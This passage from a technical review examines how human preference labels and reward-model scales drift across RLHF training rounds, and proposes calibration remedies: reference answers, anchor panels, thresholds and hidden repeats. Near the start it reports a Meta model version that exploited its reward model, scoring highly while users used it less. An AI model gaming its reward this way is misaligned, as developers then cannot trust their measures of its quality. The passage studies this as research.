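On each measure, seven of the eight versions had a positive estimate, but the exception was a different version each time. These tests also form a chain, because the control group always had the latest released version. Multiplying the changes together implies that breadth grew by 21% and depth by 74%, but the team reports no direct test of version 15 against version 7. Some of the growth was unrelated to preferences. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% when tested separately, as much as the whole version did.

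Version 12 is the clearest failure of a learned reward in the record. The reward model gave it a very high win rate on user prompts, yet people used it slightly less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now aim to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. Their results give little support to that cut-off, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. Disagreement between the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign, because only version 12 combined a very high win rate on one set with a clear loss on the other, although this evidence comes from a single failure.

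Replies averaged 52 tokens in version 1, 68 in version 8 and 45 in version 15, whereas in several of the training experiments they grew steadily longer. The filter on length differences may have helped prevent that here.

One of Meta's experiments also shows that a trait can spread without any reward for it. The team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Detecting criterion drift would therefore require checking the reward model's scores as well as the trained model's habits.

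### Customer support at Airbnb

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a smaller programme at Airbnb. Forty support agents handled more than 5,000 cases, choosing between two suggested replies and marking which of the retrieved help documents were relevant. Compared with retraining on new annotations alone, retraining on a mixture of old and new ones gave 8% higher document retrieval precision on historical data and 4% higher on recent data. This fits the AlpacaFarm finding that old comparisons are worth keeping, although the Airbnb result concerns finding documents, not scoring answers.

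The Airbnb record also shows how much working conditions can affect labels. Reviewers checked whether the preferences agents recorded were consistent with the replies they sent to customers. The agreement score was 0.64 when annotators worked from spreadsheets afterwards, and 0.83 when agents labelled replies during their normal work. A company that made this switch between two rounds could easily mistake the resulting change in labels for a change in what people prefer.

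Results also depend on which labels a team keeps. Training only on replies that agents had marked "better" or "significantly better" raised the helpfulness score from 0.69 to 0.77 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Also requiring that the agent had used the reply raised citation accuracy to 0.137 and lowered helpfulness to 0.72. If strong preferences become rarer as models improve, a fixed rule for keeping labels will select a different kind of comparison each round.

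### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Strong preferences did become rarer in an older record from Meta. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model and said how much better their choice was. Over time, the share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" labels rose sharply, and the share of "significantly better" labels fell.

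Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, which left annotators choosing between two good answers. That is plausible, but other things also changed. The team hired more annotators over time and asked for progressively harder prompts. Conversations became longer, and the average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens. Annotators could also have become more reluctant to call an answer "significantly better" after weeks of reading good ones.

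The evidence that prompts got harder is that a reward model's scores for the answers fell from batch to batch. Nie and colleagues later found that such scores can mislead, because their reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations whether or not they were harder. This is a real example of the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Longer conversations could therefore explain some of the apparent rise in difficulty in Llama 2's data.

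The test data are clearer here because the team held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. A change in the mix of labels can therefore change overall accuracy even if the reward model does as well as before on each kind of pair. If the four labels made up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 10%, 25%, 30% and 35% of a late one, overall accuracy would fall from 68% to 62%.

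The labels could also have caused scale drift, because Touvron and colleagues used them in training. They replaced the usual loss with

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer − m),

where σ is the logistic curve and the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. In one version they tested, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 otherwise. Take a pair on which 90% of annotators favour the same answer. If everyone labels their choice "significantly better", the best-fitting score gap is 5.1. If they all start to call the same difference "better", it shrinks to 4.1, although just as many people prefer each answer. Without a margin, the gap would be 2.2 in both cases. The team didn't report whether anything like this happened.

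Meta checked its Llama 2 chat models for one kind of distortion by scoring them with another reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence from its own. It did find a problem with relying on recent data. Version 3 learned only from the best answers of version 2, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

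### Anthropic's online training in 2022

Bai and colleagues show the effect of newer data on accuracy most clearly, because they trained a single reward model on data from three stages of the project and tested it on held-out comparisons from each. Its accuracy was 74% on answers from the initial model, 70% on answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on answers from the weekly updated models.

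The reward model was the same each time, so the decline in accuracy must come from the comparisons. It could be entirely due to the answers in each pair being closer in quality. If every pair in a stage had the same score gap and the reward model were perfect, 74% accuracy would correspond to a gap of 1.05 log-odds and 67% to a gap of 0.71. The updated models also supplied only 22,000 comparisons, compared with 44,000 and 52,000 on helpfulness from the earlier stages, so the reward model had less training data on the best answers.

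Turnover among annotators is another possible explanation. At one point about 20 people produced some 80% of the data, so a few arrivals or departures could have changed it noticeably. The pool did change, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved. They also discouraged repetition, which may have led experienced workers to choose more unusual topics.

A different comparison in the same work looks more like a distorted reward. As training went on, the reward model predicted much larger Elo gains than people's choices supported. The team traced part of the gap by changing one thing at a time:

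- **Conversations:** During training, the reward model scored single replies to prepared conversations, while people chatted with two versions at once. When the team scored the conversations from the human test instead, a significant part of the gap disappeared.
- **Scores or choices:** Using only the reward model's choice of winner in each pair, and ignoring the size of its scores, made little difference.
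- **Judges:** The rest of the gap was disagreement between the reward model and people about the same replies.

Much of the apparent overstatement therefore came from testing on different conversations. Overoptimisation, as seen in the gold-reward experiments, could explain the remaining disagreement without any change in the judges.

Collecting new comparisons was still worthwhile, despite any drift they contained. In a controlled test, the team trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three stages. People clearly preferred the second model.

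### Data that would separate the explanations

Better models, harder prompts and new annotators can all lower accuracy or produce more "negligibly better" labels, so we can't tell from these records how much each contributed. Companies could find out by changing only one of these at a time.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Better models produce closer pairs | The same people judge old and new pairs in the same week | They agree with each other less often on new pairs |
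| Harder prompts | The same two models answer old and new prompts | Judges agree less often on the new prompts |
| New annotators | Newcomers and experienced annotators judge the same pairs | The two groups choose differently |
| Changed instructions | Annotators receive the old or new instructions at random | Choices depend on the instructions |
| Shifting standards | The original annotators judge old pairs again, mixed in with new ones, under the old instructions | Their choices move in a consistent direction |
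| Overlap with training data | The team holds back comparisons from every batch | Accuracy on trained batches falls towards the level on unseen ones |

Having today's annotators judge old pairs again would be especially informative, but none of these companies reports having done it. If today's annotators agreed with each other on old pairs as often as the original annotators did, but often disagreed with the original choices, then the people, their instructions or their standards must have changed, because the pairs did not. If they reproduced the original choices and agreed less only on new pairs, closer answers or harder prompts would be the likelier cause. Detecting a fall in agreement from 74% to 70% with 80% probability would take about 2,000 pairs from each period, fewer than Llama 2's annotators judged in their first week.

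## Anchoring and calibration remedies

Developers need something that stays the same from round to round so they can tell a change in the scale from a change in the model. This could be a set of reference answers, a panel of old models, a written quality threshold or a batch of old pairs for people to judge again. These remedies correct different kinds of drift, and correcting one kind can hide another.

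### Setting the zero with reference answers

The simplest remedy is to fix the zero point of the reward scale, which requires no new judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. After fitting a reward model, they shifted its scores so that these references averaged zero. OpenAI did much the same for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by setting the average score of its labelers' own example answers to zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

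Subtracting the reference answers' average score also doesn't correct changes in scale or criterion. If three reference answers score 1, 2 and 3 after the first round, subtracting their average of 2 gives −1, 0 and 1. Suppose hurried judges in the next round halve the gaps between scores, and the raw scores are 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Subtracting 5 gives −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The average is zero again, but the answer whose adjusted score was 1 now gets 0.5. The average would still be zero if the new reward model ranked the three answers in the opposite order.

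To compare scores across model versions, the reward's zero point has to be set using a fixed set of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends subtracting the average reward of the current model's answers, which makes training more stable. This doesn't harm training, because a constant subtracted from every reward cancels out, but every version then averages zero, so a chart of the scores shows no progress.

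The same guide suggests dividing the reward by the answer's length to counter a bias towards long answers, but the ranking then depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. If two bad answers of 100 and 200 words both score −2, dividing gives −0.02 and −0.01, so the longer one scores higher. Adding 5 to every score before dividing gives 0.03 and 0.015, so the shorter one scores higher.

Each prompt's scores have their own zero point, so a single constant can't align them all. Sun and colleagues suggest having judges compare answers to different prompts, which would link those zero points. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, such answers differ more in score on average than two answers to the same prompt, so judges should label more of the comparisons correctly. But the proof assumes that judges are equally good at both kinds of comparison, and deciding whether a good recipe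 is better than a good mathematical proof may be harder than choosing between two recipes.

Developers can also fix the unit by dividing the scores by their standard deviation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) does this to compare reward models whose scales differ arbitrarily. Computing the standard deviation on a permanent set of answers would remove scale drift between rounds, but using each round's newest answers could create it. The standard deviation falls as a model's answers become more alike, and dividing by a smaller number stretches the scale.

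Rescaling scores can hide criterion drift even when the set is permanent. Suppose accuracy alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1, and a new reward model adds a reward for length that varies just as much and is uncorrelated with accuracy. The standard deviation rises to 1.41. Dividing the scores by 1.41 brings it back to 1, but accuracy then counts 0.71 times as much as before.

### Comparing every version with a fixed panel

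Stiennon and colleagues also had judges compare models' summaries with the human summaries in about 44% of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind their last reward models. The team didn't plan this systematically, but it gave every generation of models a common baseline. The models soon surpassed the human summaries, and judges preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time.

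A panel of opponents with a range of strengths stays useful for longer than a single opponent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that play StarCraft II against the same seven opponents. It reported an Elo rating and a worst-case measure based on each program's lowest win rate against any of the seven, since an average can hide an opponent that a program usually loses to. SAI's varied pairings in Go served a similar purpose.

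For *JP-TL-Bench*, a test of language models that translate between Japanese and English, Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) chose 20 anchors from nearly 200 models and stored their translations of 70 texts. The anchors' win rates are spaced roughly evenly from about 2% to 96%. A new model translates the same texts, and an AI judge compares each translation with the 20 stored translations of that text, making 1,400 judgments in all. A run costs about $7 and usually takes 10 to 30 minutes.

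The researchers then fit Bradley-Terry scores to these judgments and the stored judgments between anchors. They fit each new model separately, so adding another model later can't change its score, whereas it could in a public ranking with a changing pool.

The panel is already close to saturation, the point where a new model wins nearly every comparison. Gemini 3 Flash, released after Lin and Lensenmayer chose the anchors, won 97.3% of comparisons into Japanese and 97.4% into English. The table shows how precision falls near saturation. Its errors are calculated as if the anchors' published scores were exact and the 1,400 judgments were independent, so the real errors are probably larger.

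| New model's overall win rate | Standard error of its score, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 57% | 0.08 |
| 97.4% | 0.18 |
| 99.3% | 0.33 |

At a 97.4% win rate, the two strongest anchors supply about 70% of the information and the ten weakest about 1%. The benchmark's published score hides further differences because it compresses the log-odds into a 0–10 scale. Scores that round to 9.99 span about 1.1 log-odds, so two models could both show 9.99 even though one would beat the other 75% of the time.

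Developers should therefore add stronger anchors while the old ones still win some comparisons. When the newest version beats the strongest anchor in about 85% of comparisons, they can store its answers as a new anchor and compare it with the five strongest old ones. With 70 prompts, that takes 350 judgments. Fitting all the comparisons together then puts the old and new anchors on the same scale. The strong old anchors should stay in the panel for several more versions, so that new versions are compared with both old and new anchors. According to the earlier calculation of the best spacing, gaps are still efficient up to a win rate of about 92%.

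Each extension adds some error. If five anchors connect two panels, and each anchor's score has an independent standard error of 0.1 in each panel, the offset between the panels has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²)/√5, or about 0.06. After ten extensions, the accumulated standard error would be about 0.2. Lin and Lensenmayer number their panels like software releases, and a new main number means that scores should not be compared directly with those from the previous panel.

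The judge must stay fixed too. Lin and Lensenmayer use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and warn that another judge could rank the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the anchors, so it may favour its own family, although bilingual reviewers also preferred Gemini translations in spot checks. If Google withdraws the model, a new judge will have to re-evaluate the whole panel. Repeating the 14,002 judgments would cost about $66 at late-2025 prices, but human judges could be prohibitively expensive.

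### Two thresholds for level and scale

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) supplements comparisons with labels that record whether an answer clears each of two quality thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent".

In their model, the quality that judges see in an answer follows a bell curve with mean r and spread s. The mean is the answer's score, and the spread is larger when judges disagree more about it. Judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

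Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change this probability, and neither does multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number. Comparisons alone therefore leave both the zero and the unit open.

The thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, settle both. An answer passes a threshold τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals the answer's two pass rates, then

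r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Each answer gives two equations in two unknowns, its mean and spread, and these have a single solution because the thresholds differ. For example, if an answer passes thresholds of −1 and 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, then z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −0.52, so the spread is 2/1.81 = 1.11 and the mean is −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 = 0.42.

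The table shows what the formulas would give if the answer stayed the same and the judges changed.

| Judges | Pass rate, lower threshold | Pass rate, upper threshold | Calculated spread | Calculated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 1.11 | 0.42 |
| Twice as noisy | 74% | 40% | 2.21 | 0.42 |
| Stricter, with both thresholds 0.42 higher | 82% | 18% | 1.11 | 0 |

Noisier judges would shrink an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, but this method counts the added noise as a wider spread and leaves the mean unchanged. If judges become stricter, however, the mean falls even when the model's quality hasn't. The method corrects scale drift caused by noise, but because threshold labels are absolute judgments, it is exposed to the contrast effects and shifting categories described earlier.

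In practice, judges won't rate each answer hundreds of times, so Fang and colleagues train a network to predict the mean and spread from the text, using both comparisons and threshold labels. Their error bound depends mainly on the size of the smaller data set, so many comparisons can't make up for very few threshold labels.

The researchers tested the method on four public data sets in which several people or AI judges had compared each pair. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one of these, MultiPref, the method reached 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. On another benchmark, PPE-P, it was less accurate, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. On the other data sets, it mostly did better than the baselines. Using half of the threshold labels gave nearly the full benefit. The researchers also trained an AI model on the learned reward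 and scored it with a separate gold reward model. Its score held up better than the scores for two of the three baselines, which soon declined.

The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's AI models, and the baselines didn't receive them, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model's extra information rather than from fixing the scale. The method also did better in a simulation with labels drawn from known true scores, which suggests that the thresholds help by themselves. But every test covered a single round, so none measured drift.

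The thresholds would have to stay the same across repeated rounds. Fang and colleagues set theirs at fixed percentiles of the scores in the training data. If developers recalculated those percentiles each round, the same share of answers would fail however good they all were. Developers could instead keep the original cut-off scores and the model that produced them. With human judges, they could keep the written definitions and a few example answers just above and below each threshold.

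### Linking rounds through shared items

Exam boards have a similar problem when this year's students and questions both differ from last year's. One solution, called common-item linking, is to include some of the same questions in both exams. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger, and the board can use that to work out whether the new questions are harder.

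For rewards, the shared items would be a frozen set of answers that every new reward model scores. Suppose five of them scored −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first round, and a later reward model gives them −0.3, −0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. The points lie exactly on the line

new score = 0.2 + 0.5 × old score.

A score of 0 on the old scale is now 0.2, and a difference of 1 is now 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 from any new score and doubling the result converts it back to the old scale.

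Shared items can change in difficulty, which is a known weakness of this approach. A question may leak, or schools may start teaching its topic. Frozen answers have the same problem. An answer that correctly names a country's president can become wrong after the next election, even though its text is unchanged. Suppose the score of a sixth frozen answer, much longer than the others, rises from 0 to 1.0 because the new reward model scores longer answers higher. Including it would raise the estimated shift of the zero point from 0.2 to 0.33.

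Test designers look for shared questions that have moved differently from the rest and exclude them when linking the tests. Developers can do the same with shared answers, but they should record what they remove, because an answer far from the line may indicate criterion drift. For example, if the outliers are all long answers, the reward for length has probably changed.

This check fails when most of the shared items change together. If judges begin to expect sources and almost none of the frozen answers cite any, the scores of the frozen answers may all fall by a similar amount. The link would correct for this as level drift by adding the points back, which would make answers with sources appear to have improved. The frozen set therefore needs to vary in style as well as quality. It also has to stay out of training, because a reward model that had memorised the answers would give them stable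 scores even if the rest of the scale shifted.

### Hidden repeats and rater calibration

Shared items can also show whether the judges have changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against annotator drift, and Stiennon and colleagues used both. Each labeler received 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, and the team showed them cases where they disagreed with others. The researchers sometimes did the task themselves and agreed with labelers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which rose to about 95% after they discussed the cases.

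This kind of calibration keeps labelers in agreement with the researchers and one another, but everyone's standards can still shift together, for example under the shared strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. Detecting a shared shift requires comparing new judgments with earlier ones.

To check for "labeler drift", Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between their supervised model, trained only on example summaries, and the human-written reference summaries in most batches. A change in the win rate would have suggested that the labelers' preferences had changed, but it stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is some of the best direct evidence that trained judges can keep stable standards over a project, although the team trained four generations of supervised models and may not have used the same one throughout.

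A tracking pair should also have a clear favourite, because a loss of judge sensitivity is easier to detect when the two sides are far apart. Suppose the model wins 43% of the time and judges become half as sensitive. Its win rate moves only to 46.5%, and detecting that with 80% probability takes about 3,200 comparisons in each batch. For a pair of models with an 80% win rate, the same loss of sensitivity lowers it to 67%, which takes about 170 comparisons per batch to detect.

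Showing judges some pairs again, without telling them, can reveal changes in what they reward. Judges will normally change some answers even without drift. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, though the samples were too small to establish that the two rates differ. Drift would show up as changes mostly in one direction.

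Suppose judges repeat 1,000 old pairs and change their choice in 320, all with answers of different lengths. Of these changes, 190 move towards the longer answer and 130 towards the shorter. If length didn't matter, the difference would be about zero, with a standard deviation of √320, or about 18. The actual difference of 60 is more than three standard deviations, so judges have almost certainly come to favour longer answers or something that goes with length. The team must choose the repeated pairs at random, because if the shorter answer had won in most of them, chance alone would produce more changes towards longer answers.

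Having annotators relabel a small set of items can fail to detect a shift in their standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled wording in research papers, including whether it was annoying, and each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. The first gave 61 items the same label both times, and the second 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, yet the repeated items showed no significant drift. Only two of that annotator's repeated items had moved into or out of "annoying", and the test needs at least six such changes, all in one direction, to reach significance at the 5% level.

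If the repeats show a shift, developers need to know which quality caused it. Labelers for InstructGPT recorded whether each answer followed the instructions, contained made-up facts or gave harmful advice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scores each pair on 12 features and estimates how much each affects people's choices. Developers could fit the same features to the original and repeated judgments of the same pairs. If length had a larger weight the second time, that would suggest the judges had changed, because the answers are identical.

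### Strength labels

Strength labels may not fix the unit, because a judge's idea of "much better" can drift too. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which trained reward models partly on AI ratings of answers, used the rating gap between two answers as a margin, much as Llama 2 used its strength labels. It normalised the margins because the data sets used different scales. If a developer normalised by dividing each gap by the largest in its round, a gap of 2 would count as 0.5 when the largest was 4, and as 0.8 when the largest was 2.5.

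Kaufmann and colleagues rank preference strengths only within a group, such as one annotator's judgments. If each group also covers only one round, it doesn't matter if an annotator says "much better" less often in later rounds, as long as stronger preferences still get stronger labels. This prevents one source of scale drift, but it doesn't link the scales, because the rankings don't show how strengths in one round compare with those in another.

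There is only weak evidence that it helps to ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the "slight" and "clear" preference labels from MultiPref, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points. Response times, which had helped in their simulations, did poorly, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions. Extra judgments of the same pair therefore look more useful than a question about strength, though they cost more.

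Discarding weak preferences isn't a good alternative. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still improved the reward model. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

### Comparisons that skip versions

Skip comparisons, which judge the newest version against the one before its predecessor, test whether the differences measured at each step in a chain add up. Developers need to store each version so that it can answer new prompts. They should use the same prompts, instructions and mix of judges for the skip comparison as for the comparison between the newest version and its predecessor. Otherwise, a discrepancy may only reflect harder prompts or different judges.

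A single round rarely gives a clear result, because with 400 comparisons per pair the standard error of the discrepancy is about 0.17. Averaging the discrepancies over twelve rounds reduces the standard error to about 0.06. This is slightly more than 0.17/√12 because discrepancies from neighbouring rounds share a comparison and therefore some of its error.

Adding comparisons with a much older version also measures total progress more precisely. However, these skip comparisons still don't detect a steady preference for longer answers, so they don't replace checks on individual features.

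### A proposed protocol

This proposal combines these remedies for a team that collects 10,000 comparisons per round. Before the first round, the team freezes 200 varied answers, two written quality thresholds with examples, and two old models, one of which beats the other about 80% of the time. The table below shows how the team then divides each round. Its last column gives the smallest change that each check would detect with about 80% probability, calculated from the formulas above.

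| Judgments per round | Purpose | Smallest change it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 comparisons | Train the reward model, together with past data | Not a check |
| 500 hidden repeats of random old pairs | Detect changes in what judges reward | A net shift of 7 percentage points towards one feature |
| 300 comparisons of the two frozen models | Detect changes in judges' sensitivity | A fall of about 40% |
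| 1,200 comparisons of the newest version with those one, two and ten rounds back | Test whether steps add up, and measure progress | A discrepancy of 0.5 log-odds in one round |
| 400 threshold ratings of the frozen answers, outside the 10,000 | Detect stricter or more lenient absolute standards | A change of 10 percentage points in a pass rate |

The team should check for criterion drift before rescaling, because rescaling can hide it. If the repeats show an unwanted shift, such as towards longer answers, the team should retrain the judges and collect the affected comparisons again. If the shift is intended, perhaps because the instructions have changed, judges should rate the frozen answers under both the old and new instructions so that the team can start a new version of the scale with a known link to the old one.

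If the repeats show no consistent direction but the frozen models' win rate has moved towards 50%, the judges have probably become less sensitive. A drop from 80% to 67%, for example, halves the log-odds. The team should then check that the spread of the frozen answers' scores has also halved, since a reward model trained partly on older data may have changed less than the judges. If it has, the team would double the new reward scores or halve the penalty strength β, then set the frozen answers' average score to zero. When the newest version starts to beat the best frozen answers about 85% of the time, the team should add some of the new version's answers to the frozen set and keep the old ones for several more rounds.

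Nobody has tested this combination. A gold-reward experiment would be an easy first trial, because researchers could halve the simulated judge's sensitivity in one round, add a preference for length in another, and check whether the protocol identified each change correctly.
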